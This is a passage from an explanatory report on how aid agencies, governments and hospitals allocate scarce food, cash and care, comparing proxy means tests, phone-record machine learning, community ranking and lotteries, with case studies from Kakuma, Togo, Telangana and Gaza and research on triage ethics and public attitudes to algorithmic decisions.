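| Lottery | 21% | 29% |
| Choosing by area | 24% | 45–48% |
| Community ranking | 26% | Not tested |
| Mobile phone records | 32% | 50% |
| Proxy means test | 52% | 63% |

The proxy means test in Bangladesh was close to a best case. It used 45 traits and recent data, and the researchers didn't exclude traits that households could easily misreport. They fitted the weights with LASSO, a machine-learning method that drops traits adding little to the prediction. The result is still a weighted sum that anyone could check by hand, so machine learning can help produce a fairly simple formula.

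The community ranking did little better than a lottery, which is surprising given how much neighbours know about each other. This may be partly because the researchers judged every method by consumption, while residents were asked to find the households with the lowest socio-economic status. Residents were more likely to choose widows and widowers, perhaps because they recognised hardship that spending doesn't capture. This difference probably doesn't fully explain the result, because residents' rankings matched households' own sense of their poverty only about as well as phone records did. Most earlier studies also found proxy means tests more accurate than communities, though by a smaller margin.

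All the methods do worse when there is less difference between households to detect, which is a serious problem in refugee camps, where nearly everyone is poor.

More accurate screening also costs more. Screening 100,000 households in Bangladesh with a proxy means test would take about $177,900 of a $5 million budget, compared with $46,600 for phone records. Each selected household would get $229 instead of $236, a small loss given that the test would find far more of the poorest. In Togo, the researchers assumed that a survey would cost $4 per household, the median in published studies, and phone records did slightly better. The cheaper method works better when a programme has to screen many households and has little money for each.

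### What WFP knows about its own lists

Those comparisons come from research projects. WFP's evaluation, which covers January 2019 to May 2025, is the best recent evidence on everyday practice. The evaluators conducted 301 interviews, held focus groups with 423 people and surveyed 91 employees from 52 country offices. They visited the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Jordan, Nigeria, Sri Lanka and South Sudan, and studied Haiti and the Dominican Republic remotely.

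Earlier audits had found that WFP did not systematically measure its targeting errors. Jordan was the only one of the seven countries where WFP compared the food security of people who received aid with that of people who didn't. In Haiti, it asked people whether they thought the right households were on the list. The evaluators therefore relied on documents, interviews and staff opinion, rather than a count of who was left hungry, when they judged the methods largely appropriate.

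They also concluded that how well staff carry out a method often matters more than which method they choose. Partner charities sometimes worked with little supervision, and appeals worked better in some countries than in others. People in affected communities generally understood that WFP wanted to reach the most vulnerable, but often didn't know how it made decisions. In several places WFP still restricts that information.

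These weaknesses will matter more as lists get shorter. WFP has tended to spread food thinly, and more than 90% of its general food rations in 2023 fell short of nutritional needs (80% in 2024). It now advises its offices to avoid rations below 70% of daily requirements, after allowing for what households can provide themselves, and it plans to give fewer people better rations in 2026–2029. A household left off the list will then miss out on more food than it would if everyone's rations were thin. Meanwhile, WFP is cutting several targeting adviser posts and closing the targeting hub it shares with UNHCR. *Who Gets Aid in a Resource-Constrained Environment* (2026), by GPPi, the research institute that carried out the evaluation, also starts from the widening gap between needs and funds.

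### Four categories in Kakuma

In the Kakuma camp and the neighbouring Kalobeyei settlement, in north-western Kenya, a list of who receives food aid replaced rations for everyone. For decades before that, agencies had based aid on family size, regardless of wealth, according to the Refugee Law Initiative's *Rethinking Refugee Differentiated Assistance Model* (2025).

In April 2025, the Kenyan government began entering refugees from Kakuma and the Dadaab camps in its Enhanced Single Registry, a national database for social programmes. WFP's Kenya brief for June gives a total of 102,177 households (WFP, 2025). WFP and UNHCR then used the registry to sort households into four categories under a policy called Differentiated Assistance.

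| Category | WFP's description | Ration from August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly vulnerable | 40% of the minimum food basket |
| 2 | Limited ability to meet basic needs | 20% |
| 3 | Partially self-reliant | None |
| 4 | Self-reliant | None |

WFP's briefs for June and August identify the data source but give no formula, weights or cut-offs, and neither mentions machine learning. A notice on ReliefWeb describes the data as demographic and socioeconomic. The magazine D+C reports that Category 1 includes households headed by children, elderly people or people with disabilities, which suggests fixed rules for at least some families. A family in Category 4 could not have used these documents to check its result. Welthungerhilfe, a German aid organisation, reports from WFP's Nairobi office that another 11% of households had no category.

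According to WFP's August brief (2025), food reached 512,887 people across Kakuma, Kalobeyei and Dadaab that month, or 69% of the population, so about 230,000 people received none. Dividing the same food equally would have given everyone between 14% and 28% of the basket, depending on how many people were in each of the top two categories. Leaving out almost a third of the population did not free enough food to give the most vulnerable adequate rations. Everyone who received food still got far less than the 70% in WFP's guidance.

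Refugees were growing angry before the first distribution. WFP had suspended cash payments in June and cut rations to 32% of the basket, the lowest level ever in Kenya's refugee operation. On 28 July, demonstrations in Kalobeyei turned violent. *Examining the Link between Aid, Integration, and Support for Refugees* (MacDonald, 2025), a preliminary study that included interviews with 18 refugee leaders, reports that refugees burned down the distribution centre there. The leaders attributed the later absence of protests to the heavy police presence, so that absence is not evidence that people accepted the list.

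About 3,600 people left the camp between July and 22 August, more than half of that year's departures up to then, according to UNHCR figures in EWN's *More than 6,000 flee Kenya refugee camp as aid shortages worsen* (2025). UNHCR warned against attributing the departures to a single cause but confirmed that some refugees had raised concerns about their categories.

According to the Refugee Law Initiative's article, many extremely vulnerable households ended up in Categories 3 and 4. One source of error was fear. MacDonald found that many people in Category 3 had refused to take part in the original assessment because they thought it would force them to become Kenyan citizens under the Shirika Plan, the government's plan to turn the camps into integrated settlements. Because of this distrust, the assessment lacked information about them, and families may have lost their food as a result.

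Refugees could appeal through a Joint Recourse Mechanism, which moved some households into more vulnerable categories. WFP planned an extra distribution for these households in September. The briefs don't report how many households appealed, how many succeeded or how long they waited. Jemo Emot, a South Sudanese refugee who documented the cuts on TikTok, told the Daily Nation that no corrections had come after a long wait (*Refugees in Kakuma document hunger, survival as aid cuts bite*). By early October, WFP was running a new verification survey to deal with misclassification, and more people were reportedly taking part.

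The agencies' main reason for the policy was a lack of money. In June, WFP expected its contributions for Kenya to fall by more than 65% from 2024, though its *Kenya Annual Country Report 2025* puts the eventual reduction at 35%. In the report, WFP also describes the policy as a deliberate move, led by the Kenyan government, from blanket aid towards self-reliance, and blames the tensions partly on misinformation and political interference.

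Critics reply that targeting makes little sense in such a poor place. allAfrica's *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*, by researchers with data on households in Kakuma, argues that wrongly including a household does little harm there, because almost everyone is poor and families share what they have, but wrongly excluding one can be fatal. Casual jobs and irregular remittances also make it expensive to keep categories accurate.

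WFP's own figures support much of this criticism. According to its annual report, 82% of refugee households remained fully dependent on aid. That is hard to reconcile with a list that covered 69% of people, although one figure counts households and the other individuals. The Bangladesh results also suggest that households this similar would be hard to separate by any method. The agencies have a good argument for giving more to a household that cannot earn anything, but a much weaker one for giving Category 3 nothing.

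New donations allowed WFP to soften the policy. In late September, it announced a monthly cash payment of 530 Kenyan shillings (about $3.55) per person for Category 3, intended to cover 20% of the food basket. By the end of the year, rations for the most vulnerable had risen to 60%. Category 4 still received nothing when MacDonald's study ended, and people in the top two categories were sharing their food with neighbours in the bottom two.

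MacDonald also surveyed 300 Kenyans living near the camp about who was responsible for the cuts. In May they divided the blame roughly equally between Donald Trump, whose administration had cut US aid, and UN agencies. In July they put more of the blame on Trump, but by September it had shifted back towards the agencies.

### Phone records in Togo

Machine learning had a much clearer role in Togo. When the government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, it had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, had not recorded wealth. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped the government extend the programme to the rural poor.

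The government first chose the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, or small districts. It used estimates from a machine-learning model of the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in the country, based on satellite images. The researchers then surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers in those cantons and estimated how poor each one was. They matched the answers to records of how people used their phones, but not of what they said, and trained a second model to predict poverty from those records alone. This model could score subscribers the researchers had not surveyed.

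To apply, a person dialled a code on a basic phone and entered a voter ID. Applicants with a low enough score immediately received money in their mobile account. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (Kahn, Pere and colleagues, 2024) reports that the others got a text saying they weren't eligible at this time. The decision was automated, but people had chosen the areas, the budget and what the model would predict.

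The programme had enough money for 29% of people in the chosen cantons. The model correctly selected 47% of the poorest 29% and missed the other 53%. The other methods available to the government would have missed 59% to 78%. The researchers had no consumption data for this comparison, so they identified the poorest with a proxy means test that captured only about 48% of the variation in consumption. Most of the model's gain over choosing by area disappeared when the model or the phone data was about 18 months old.

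People also missed out because they did not apply or could not complete registration. About 40% of registered voters in the eligible areas tried to apply, and 72% of applicants completed registration, after an average of four attempts. If these steps were independent of the model's errors, only about 14 of every 100 poor voters would have received money. A better model alone could not have reached people who never applied. The model was no more likely to wrongly exclude poor women than poor men, but only 33% of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71% of rural men, and a shortage of places can widen such a gap.

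The method is also hard to explain to someone it rejects. In the ration case, a clerk could point to the entry for the absent son and correct it. The Togo score depended on a complex combination of phone habits, so a rejected applicant had no comparable entry to dispute. The researchers tested a simpler rule that selected the people who spent least on calls and texts. It was easy to understand, but it found only 32% of the poorest, barely more than a lottery would.

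Kahn and colleagues asked 32 people in rural Togo about the privacy of phone data. The respondents worried less about government surveillance than about shame, jealousy among neighbours and loss of autonomy. In earlier pilot interviews, some people wrongly assumed that the phone data included the content of their calls.

Later research supports using phone data as a supplement. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, describes a study in Afghanistan where a combination of phone records and survey data reached an AUC of 0.78 (the same measure as the AUROC for triage scores). In the Bangladesh study, however, models given both kinds of data generally did no better than models given only the better of the two.

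### Ration cards in Telangana

While Novissi used software to hand out new money, the Indian state of Telangana used it to check whether families should keep the ration cards that entitled them to subsidised food. Its system, Samagra Vedika, gathers records from many sources and links those that appear to concern the same person. For example, a family linked to a car may appear too rich to qualify for a ration card.

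Linking records is difficult because offices may spell the same person's name differently and many people share a name. Linking programs typically score how similar two records are and treat them as a match if the score is above a threshold. Even a low error rate can harm many families. Suppose 50,000 of a million families with cards own a car. A program correctly identifies 45,000 of them but wrongly links a car to 2% of the other 950,000 families, which is 19,000. Of the 64,000 families it flags, about 30% have no car.

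Maher Bee's family lost access to subsidised grain because the system wrongly recorded that they owned a car. The Pulitzer Center published her case as part of an investigation with Al Jazeera. In response to the reports, Amnesty International (2024) raised concerns about the rights to social security and privacy.

Jayesh Ranjan, a senior state official, defended the system in response to the investigation. He said in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, whereas Samagra Vedika was transparent and accountable. Corruption is a good reason to limit discretion, but a family gains little from transparency if it learns of the decision only when its card stops working.

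In April 2022, the Supreme Court of India (2022) considered a complaint that the state of Telangana had cancelled 1.9 million ration cards without giving the holders a hearing. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* puts the figure at 2.1 million and reports that the state had used 17 parameters. Both totals include any cards the state was right to cancel, so they don't show how often the system was wrong. The court ordered officials to verify all the cancelled cards in the field and to deal quickly with complaints.

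Redress was slow even for people who went to court. Bee and at least four other women took their cases to the state's High Court, which found in November 2023 that two of them were eligible for food. They still had to wait for the state to issue new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. Posidex Technologies, the company that runs the system, didn't answer the reporters' questions. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that in January 2024 the state was using the same technology to process applications for new cards. Rights groups have since demanded an audit and human review before anyone loses a benefit, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop illegal unified card plan*.

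### WFP's digital tools and the Gaza breach

WFP's public plans for 2026 include more innovation, digital tools and what the Sustainability ME News article calls "data-driven targeting". That phrase could describe a machine-learning model, a paper scorecard or a proxy means test. The evaluation lists satellite imagery among the less common sources that offices use to set priorities, well behind food security surveys and community consultations. Software that analyses such images can help choose districts, as it did in Togo, but it can't identify which family in a refugee camp has lost its income.

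Digital registration is a more immediate concern for many recipients because they must hand over personal data before they can get help. In Gaza, people can register for food and cash through WFP's People Portal, which WFP credits with reducing paperwork and response times. More than 2 million people had submitted their details, according to ICTJ's *Data of 600,000 Gaza Households Exposed in WFP Cyber-Attack* (2026).

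On 31 May 2026, WFP used Telegram to tell aid recipients in Gaza that intruders had accessed their data. *Data of 600,000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber-attack*, by Goldberg and Loy, reports that the breach affected about 600,000 households and may be the largest known exposure of aid recipients' data. The breach exposed names, identification numbers, phone numbers and locations. The Record's *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* adds that the location data included people's neighbourhoods. In a war zone, that information could help someone find a particular family. WFP opened an investigation, and nobody had claimed responsibility by 2 June.

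7amleh's *WFP must protect Palestinian data*, a statement by a Palestinian digital rights group, dates the breach to 14 May, so people waited 17 days for a warning. It also cites reports that WFP staff had already identified the weakness. The group acknowledges that WFP was the victim of an attack, but argues that people who must register to eat have not meaningfully consented to the use of their data. They also have little chance of suing WFP, since UN agencies generally have legal immunity.

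## Choices made before any case arrives

The nurse in the invented hospital case had a few minutes to triage the woman, and the clerk in the ration case probably had less time for the family's form. Other people had already settled much of what would happen to the woman and the family by choosing what the software would predict, whose records it would learn from, which errors mattered most and where the cut-off would lie. Each choice favours some people in need over others and applies to every later case.

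### What the system predicts

A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients has no direct record of sickness, so analysts train the model to predict a substitute, such as bills, admissions or deaths. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed how badly this can go wrong in commercial software that US health systems used to pick patients with complex needs for extra help. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

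An algorithm that uses cost as a substitute for sickness can underestimate how sick Black patients are. Sicker people generally cost more to treat, but Black patients in the US have less access to care, and health systems spend less on them. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

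Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every month, and her care costs $9,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments, and her care costs $3,000. A model that ranks patients by predicted cost will place the second person far lower, even if it predicts both bills perfectly. A more accurate algorithm would not fix this, and testing how well the software predicts costs would not reveal it.

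Triage software that predicts admission has a milder version of this weakness, because past admissions depended partly on doctors' decisions. A proxy means test predicts consumption, so it may miss hardship that neighbours see in a widow's household.

The choice of whose records to use also matters. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) note in *The Accuracy Trap* that scores are typically less accurate for marginalised people, who have sparser records and less previous contact with the services that keep them.

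Allocating care by expected benefit may work better than allocating it by risk. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ferzana (2026) simulated 500 emergency patients competing for 50 scans and 30 monitored beds. One policy gave these to patients whose risk exceeded a threshold. The other gave them to patients whose risk they would reduce most, with extra weight for severe illness, and it scored 18–25% higher with equally accurate predictions. That result was almost guaranteed, because Ferzana scored both policies on roughly what only the second tried to maximise. Benefit is also harder to estimate than risk in a real hospital, because no record shows what would have happened to the same patient without the bed.

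### Which errors count as worse

A cut-off on a risk score implies an exchange rate between under-triage and over-triage. Call the harm from under-triaging a critically ill patient U and the harm from over-triaging anyone else O. For a patient whose probability of critical illness is p, high priority does less harm on average when

p × U > (1 − p) × O, or p > O / (O + U)

In the hospital case, a cut-off of 4% makes sense if a missed emergency is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, and a cut-off of 2.5% makes sense if it is 39 times as bad. The hospital used 4%, so the woman, whose estimated risk was 3%, had to wait. She would not have waited under the lower cut-off. A committee can easily approve a cut-off without discussing how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm.

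Quebec and Ontario wrote down their cut-offs in advance when they planned for a shortage of intensive care beds during COVID-19. *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care* (Bouthillier, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) describes the plans. Doctors, not software, would estimate each patient's risk of dying within 12 months. At the first level of crisis, patients with a risk above 80% would not start intensive care. The limit would fall to 50% at the second level and 30% at the third, so a patient with a 40% risk would qualify at the first two levels but not at the third.

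### Most lives, worst-off first or equal chances

Any cut-off reflects a view of what triage is for. One aim is to save the most lives, which favours patients who are likely to survive if treated. Another is to help the worst-off first. A third is to give everyone an equal chance through a lottery.

These aims conflict even with two patients and one ventilator. Suppose the ventilator would raise a frail patient's chance of survival from 10% to 20%, and a stronger patient's from 50% to 100%.

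| Aim | Frail patient's chance of survival | Stronger patient's chance of survival | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives saved | 10% | 100% | 1.1 |
| Worst-off first | 20% | 50% | 0.7 |
| Equal chances by lottery | 15% | 75% | 0.9 |

Hospitals usually put the sickest first in normal times, but many crisis plans switch to saving the most lives. New York's 2015 ventilator guidelines, for example, made that their primary goal. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, built an economic model of this shift. It scores a policy by its overall welfare v:

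v = (1 − w) × average survival + w × survival of the worst-off patient

The weight w rises with v, so the worst-off count for more when society is doing well. In the simplest version w equals v, which gives

v = average / (1 + average − worst-off)

In an example with 100 patients, 17 are frail, and survival chances are the same as in the table. With 50 ventilators, treating the frail first scores 0.434 and treating the strongest first scores 0.431, so the frail go first. With 20 ventilators, the scores are 0.367 and 0.372, so the strongest go first. The order changes with the number of ventilators, even though treating the frail first is expected to save 6.8 fewer lives in both situations.

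The scores are so close that a slightly different rule for w would move the tipping point, and medical data can't establish which rule is right. Planners still have to choose an ethical view, which they can then use the model to express consistently.

Consistency is hard to achieve when the choice of rule depends on the outcome. Suppose a planner treats welfare below 0.4 as a crisis and then saves the most lives, but otherwise judges a policy only by its worst-off patient. With one ventilator and two patients, the crisis rule produces an average survival probability of 0.55, which is too high to count as a crisis. The normal rule leaves the worst-off patient with a survival probability of 0.2, which does count as one, so each rule leads back to the other. The Canadian plans avoided this loop by tying each level to the demand for beds.

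Echenique and colleagues also model the opposite shift, in which the worst-off gain priority as conditions worsen. Early vaccination campaigns that start with the most vulnerable fit this pattern. So does food aid when WFP concentrates on the hungriest areas as its budget tightens. The shifts probably differ because a ventilator may do little for a dying patient, whereas food usually does the most good for the hungriest person.

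### What the public preferred

*Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Buckwalter and Peterson, 2020) reports three online experiments with 1,868 US residents, run in April and May 2020. In the first two, each participant read about one hospital triage policy and rated it from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. The table's last column comes from the second experiment, in which the hospital could take a resource from one patient to give it to another.

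| Policy | Enough for everyone | Not enough | Taking from a current patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest first | 5.73 | 5.10 | 4.05 |
| Most lives saved | 5.36 | 4.59 | 3.86 |
| Order of arrival | 5.08 | 3.50 | 4.54 (never take it away) |
| Value to society | 3.38 | 2.23 | 2.32 |

People approved of both "sickest first" and "most lives saved", although a hospital often can't do both in a crisis. The description of "sickest first" didn't mention that it might lead to more deaths overall, which may have raised its rating.

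In the third experiment, participants learned that saving the most lives put a particular group at a disadvantage. The hospital then either kept its policy or gave the group equal priority, even though it knew this meant fewer people would recover in total. When the group was people of colour, equal priority raised the average rating from 3.90 to 4.91. For elderly people, people with disabilities and people with addictions, the differences were not statistically significant.

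An average can also hide sharp disagreement between communities. Buckwalter and Peterson cite an earlier study in Maryland in which 83% of participants from Howard County found saving the most lives "always or often" acceptable. In East Baltimore, which has many traditionally Black communities, only 33% did.

Bouthillier and colleagues gave 47 Canadians a day of teaching by experts and then half a day to deliberate. The participants first tried to avoid choosing between patients by calling for more investment in health care. Most favoured giving priority to those with the best chance of survival, but they wanted fairness to correct for the harm this could do to disadvantaged groups. One participant suggested letting AI decide, to reduce bias, but someone would still have had to tell the AI which aim to pursue.

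The Canadians generally accepted a lottery only as a last resort. In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries between November 2020 and May 2021 and found similar reluctance. Participants read about a clinic with 500 vaccine doses for 1,000 nurses. Half rated a lottery for allocating the doses, which scored 37 out of 100 on average, and half rated a committee of expert physicians, which scored 61. The committee scored higher in every country, though support for the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India.

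Many ethicists are more favourable to lotteries, especially for choosing between similar patients. A lottery is cheap, easy to understand and hard to manipulate, but it can give a scarce treatment to someone who gains little from it. In an earlier experiment that Thomas and colleagues describe, most of the Dutch students judged two patients equally deserving, yet only 17% chose to toss a coin between them.

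### Why scarcity magnifies group differences

If two groups differ slightly on average, the relative difference in their chances of getting a place grows as places become scarcer.

Two hypothetical groups, A and B, each have 10,000 people whose scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread. A's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher, so the two curves mostly overlap.

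| Cut-off | Places for A | Places for B | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's mean | 5,000 | 3,821 | 1.31 | 11.8 percentage points |
| Top 2% of A | 200 | 93 | 2.15 | 1.1 percentage points |

The ratio grows because a bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its end. At a high cut-off, B's curve has thinned much more than A's. Moon and colleagues derive an approximation for high cut-offs:

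ratio ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ)

Here t is the cut-off, Δ is the gap between the group averages, and ρ, which runs from 0 to 1, is how accurately the score ranks people. The three terms multiply, so greater accuracy widens the ratio most when places are scarcest.

However, the gap in percentage points shrinks as the ratio grows, so whether scarcity makes things worse depends on the measure. Moon and colleagues defend the ratio by arguing that everyone's chances are small under severe rationing, so any gap in percentage points will look small too. That is a good reason to report the ratio, but readers also need the percentage-point gap to see how many people the difference affects.

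Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, reach a similar conclusion without using bell curves. They compare strict ranking, which serves one category fully before moving to the next, with fixed shares for each category. They use shelter data from a large North American city, where refugees made up a larger share of families than of single adults. If the city housed only 5% of the shelter population and put families first, 5.5% of refugees would get housing, compared with 4.4% of others, giving refugees a 26% higher chance. Reserving 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults would reduce that advantage to 13%, but it would also house some single adults ahead of families the city considered more vulnerable. The result depends on the 70/30 split, which the researchers chose arbitrarily, and on the assumption that everyone within a category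 has the same chance.

The bell-curve model makes stronger assumptions, including that the two groups have equal spread and equally accurate scores. The larger ratio also isn't necessarily unjust. In US breast cancer data, Moon and colleagues found that if only the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk of death got a resource, 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of White patients would receive it. If the resource were extra treatment and the predictions were right, this would direct help to the group in greater danger. If a hospital instead favoured patients with the best chance of survival, the same difference in risk would count against Black patients.

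### Whether a less precise ranking is fairer

Moon and colleagues argue that imprecision has acted as an unintended buffer, because random errors give people from the lower-scoring group some chance of a place. They represent an imprecise score as

score = ρ × need + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

With ρ = 0.5, the gap between the average scores of A and B falls from 0.3 to 0.15. The table applies this formula to the 293 places in the second row of the previous example, assuming the original scores measured need perfectly. It also shows two lotteries.

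| Method | Places for A | Places for B | Ratio | Neediest 293 who get a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 200 | 93 | 2.15 | 293 |
| Noisy ranking (ρ = 0.5) | 174 | 119 | 1.46 | About 45 |
| Lottery among the neediest 586 | 195 | 98 | 1.99 | About 147 |
| Lottery among everyone | About 147 | About 147 | 1.00 | About 4 |

The noisy ranking narrows the ratio, which is fairer to Group B as a whole, but it is much worse for the members who need help most. The group gains 26 places, yet only about 14 of its 93 neediest members still get one.

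If the gap between the groups comes from a bad target, as it did when the target was health care costs, noise hides some of the bias. Choosing a better target would deal with the cause.

A lottery among people with similar scores is easier to defend than a noisy ranking. It does little for the ratio in this example, but it keeps many more places for the neediest. The real loss to the neediest may also be smaller than the table shows, because scores are imprecise and small differences between them may mean nothing. Everyone in the lottery also knows that chance decided, whereas a noisy score can look like a judgement of their need. Pennsylvania endorsed a weighted lottery for scarce COVID-19 drugs. A weighted lottery can give some groups better odds without guaranteeing anyone a place.

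Moon and colleagues recommend that agencies calculate the ratio for a range of budgets and levels of accuracy. This would show officials which groups a funding cut would affect most before it happens.

### Who could choose openly

The Canadian participants wanted governments to put triage protocols into policy or emergency legislation before a crisis. A legislature or health ministry can debate whether to save the most lives, but it is unlikely to set every weight in a formula. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tested a way for the people involved to set those weights themselves.

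They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread food more fairly without sending its volunteer drivers too far.

Three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors took part over a year (one "volunteer" was a couple). Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The options differed in travel time, local poverty, access to food, number of clients and past donations. A machine-learning method used the answers to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed every stage, ten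 chose the machine-learning model and five chose their own rule.

For each new donation, all 23 models rank the possible recipients, and software combines the rankings using the Borda rule. With m recipients, the one a model ranks first gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to zero. The software shows a dispatcher the 12 organisations with the most points, along with how each group ranked them. The dispatcher makes the final choice.

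Participants also discussed how much each group's vote should count. On average, they gave staff 46% of the total weight, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Since only three staff members took part, each staff member's model counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's.

Lee and colleagues tested the rule on records of 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which runs from 0 when all organisations get equal shares to 100 when one gets everything, fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the rule. The median poverty rate in the areas receiving food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

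This was a simulation, so it doesn't show whether drivers would have accepted the trips or dispatchers would have followed the advice. Participation also doesn't fully explain the more even distribution, since choosing recipients at random brought the index down to 32. But the participants' rule favoured poorer areas, which random choice would not have done.

Through the process, staff also discovered that they disagreed about how much weight to give poverty and the size of an organisation. One staff member emphasised poverty and income when writing a rule but travel time when comparing pairs, so the way researchers ask the question can affect the values they record. Participants generally considered the process fair, although one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access.

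The people who would eat the food had no vote, and Lee and colleagues relied on staff at recipient organisations to represent them. This was partly because the charity had no contact details for the people receiving the food, and partly because those people generally knew nothing about how it arrived. All but one of the participants were White, and their average household income was $65,700. In the ration case, a similar process would leave the partner charity to represent the family's interests.

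In *Co-designing algorithms for governance*, Dekker also calls for government and society to work together on designing algorithms that manage supplies in refugee camps. This is still harder to do than to propose. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) cites WeBuildAI's voting method as a possible model for collective control of AI, but its researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally.

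## How people judge decisions made by software

The people who spent a year helping a Pittsburgh food charity write its scoring rule generally thought the process was fair. Most people, though, encounter an algorithm that someone else built, often when it turns them down. Researchers have run many surveys and experiments on whether the public would accept such decisions, and the results conflict.

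*Resource Allocation by Algorithms: People Prefer Almost Any Alternative*, published in AI and Society, reports one of the results least favourable to algorithms. More than 1,400 people judged five ways of allocating five goods, including a kidney and shelter from a hurricane. Algorithms ranked near the bottom, though they did less badly for essential goods. The sense that nobody can see how an algorithm reaches its decision accounted for much of the gap.

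Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked a nationally representative sample of US parents how schools should share out scarce tutoring. The options were an algorithm that predicts which students are at risk of doing badly, a school counsellor's judgement, parents' requests, fixed administrative rules and a lottery. Parents rated the algorithm as fairer than the alternatives, especially the lottery.

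Both studies compared algorithms with several other methods, so the number of options doesn't explain the difference, but what participants knew about the algorithm may. The parents in Johnson and Zhang's survey knew that the algorithm looked for struggling students. They judged each method largely by how well they thought it directed help to those in need, which people can't judge if they find an algorithm opaque.

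Parents' preferences also differed by class and politics. Parents with lower incomes and less education, and conservative parents, preferred to rely on what counsellors and parents know about a child, while better-off and liberal parents preferred the algorithm's impersonal approach. Earlier research on schools suggested a different pattern, because schools respond more readily to advantaged parents, who therefore have more to lose from an impersonal method.

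### A person or a program

Many experiments offer a simpler choice between a person and a program. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024) asked UK residents about imaginary centres that manage waiting lists for non-emergency care such as physiotherapy. In one experiment, 300 people judged 40 centres each. Every centre had one to five stars for avoiding errors, avoiding bias, showing compassion, and making intelligent decisions while communicating well. Half the participants saw only centres run by staff, and the other half only centres run by computer programs.

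Participants rated how appropriate it was for each centre to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. Staff averaged 2.89 and programs 2.58. However, a program with four stars for avoiding errors and three for everything else scored 3.00, slightly more than staff with three stars throughout. Even five stars for compassion didn't raise a program's score to that of average staff.

In the next experiment, 153 people compared a program with staff directly, on a scale from −3 (staff most appropriate) to +3 (program most appropriate). When the two performed equally, the average was −0.24. The table shows the results when the program did better on one quality and equally well on the others.

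| Quality on which the program excels | Better than staff | Much better than staff |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding errors | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Intelligence and communication | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Avoiding bias | 0.22 | 0.67 |

The preference for human decision-makers was weak enough for a single advantage to reverse it. Whether the centre had to follow strict rules or could set its own also made no significant difference. If that second result holds more widely, an agency may gain little public support by replacing a machine-learning model with a fixed formula.

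The participants had an independent panel's verdict on how well each centre performed, which patients rarely get. A hospital trying to persuade its patients has weaker evidence. For example, several evaluators of the triage program TriageGO have a financial interest in it.

In the first of a set of experiments published in 2022, 76.7% of participants wanted a human resources manager rather than an AI program to judge their job application. They thought the program would be more impartial, but that the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job.

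In a second experiment, 369 people learned that the human decision-maker was biased. When the bias was in their favour, 63% chose the human, but only 19% did when it was against them. When they didn't know the direction of the bias, 63% chose the AI. People apparently value impartiality most when bias might hurt them. The scenarios guaranteed that the program would ignore race, gender, age and social class. Buyers of real software get no such guarantee, and one US program underestimated how sick Black patients were.

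In the study reported in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), a human or an algorithm redistributed two players' earnings from three tasks between them, according to Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*. More than 60% of participants preferred the algorithm, and concern about human bias didn't explain this preference. Yet participants rated the decisions better when a human made them.

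People may choose a procedure and then dislike its results. An aid agency that consults camp residents about how to select households may get support for a formula, but that support could disappear when the agency publishes the list of chosen households.

### Why the results differ

People's judgments of an algorithm depend heavily on what it is compared with. Parents found the algorithm fairer than a lottery by a particularly wide margin, and in the 14-country survey on vaccines, a lottery scored far below a committee of physicians. An algorithm is therefore likely to look better beside a lottery than beside a doctor. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) deliberately left out any alternative in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, because earlier studies had generally found that people prefer a human when the question mentions one.

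Of 172 UK participants in one study, 69.2% found it acceptable to use AI to allocate livers. This figure measures tolerance, since a person can find AI acceptable and still prefer a committee. It also doesn't reflect the choice transplant services often face, between a simple formula and a more complicated one. They already rank patients with formulas such as MELD, which estimates urgency from three blood tests.

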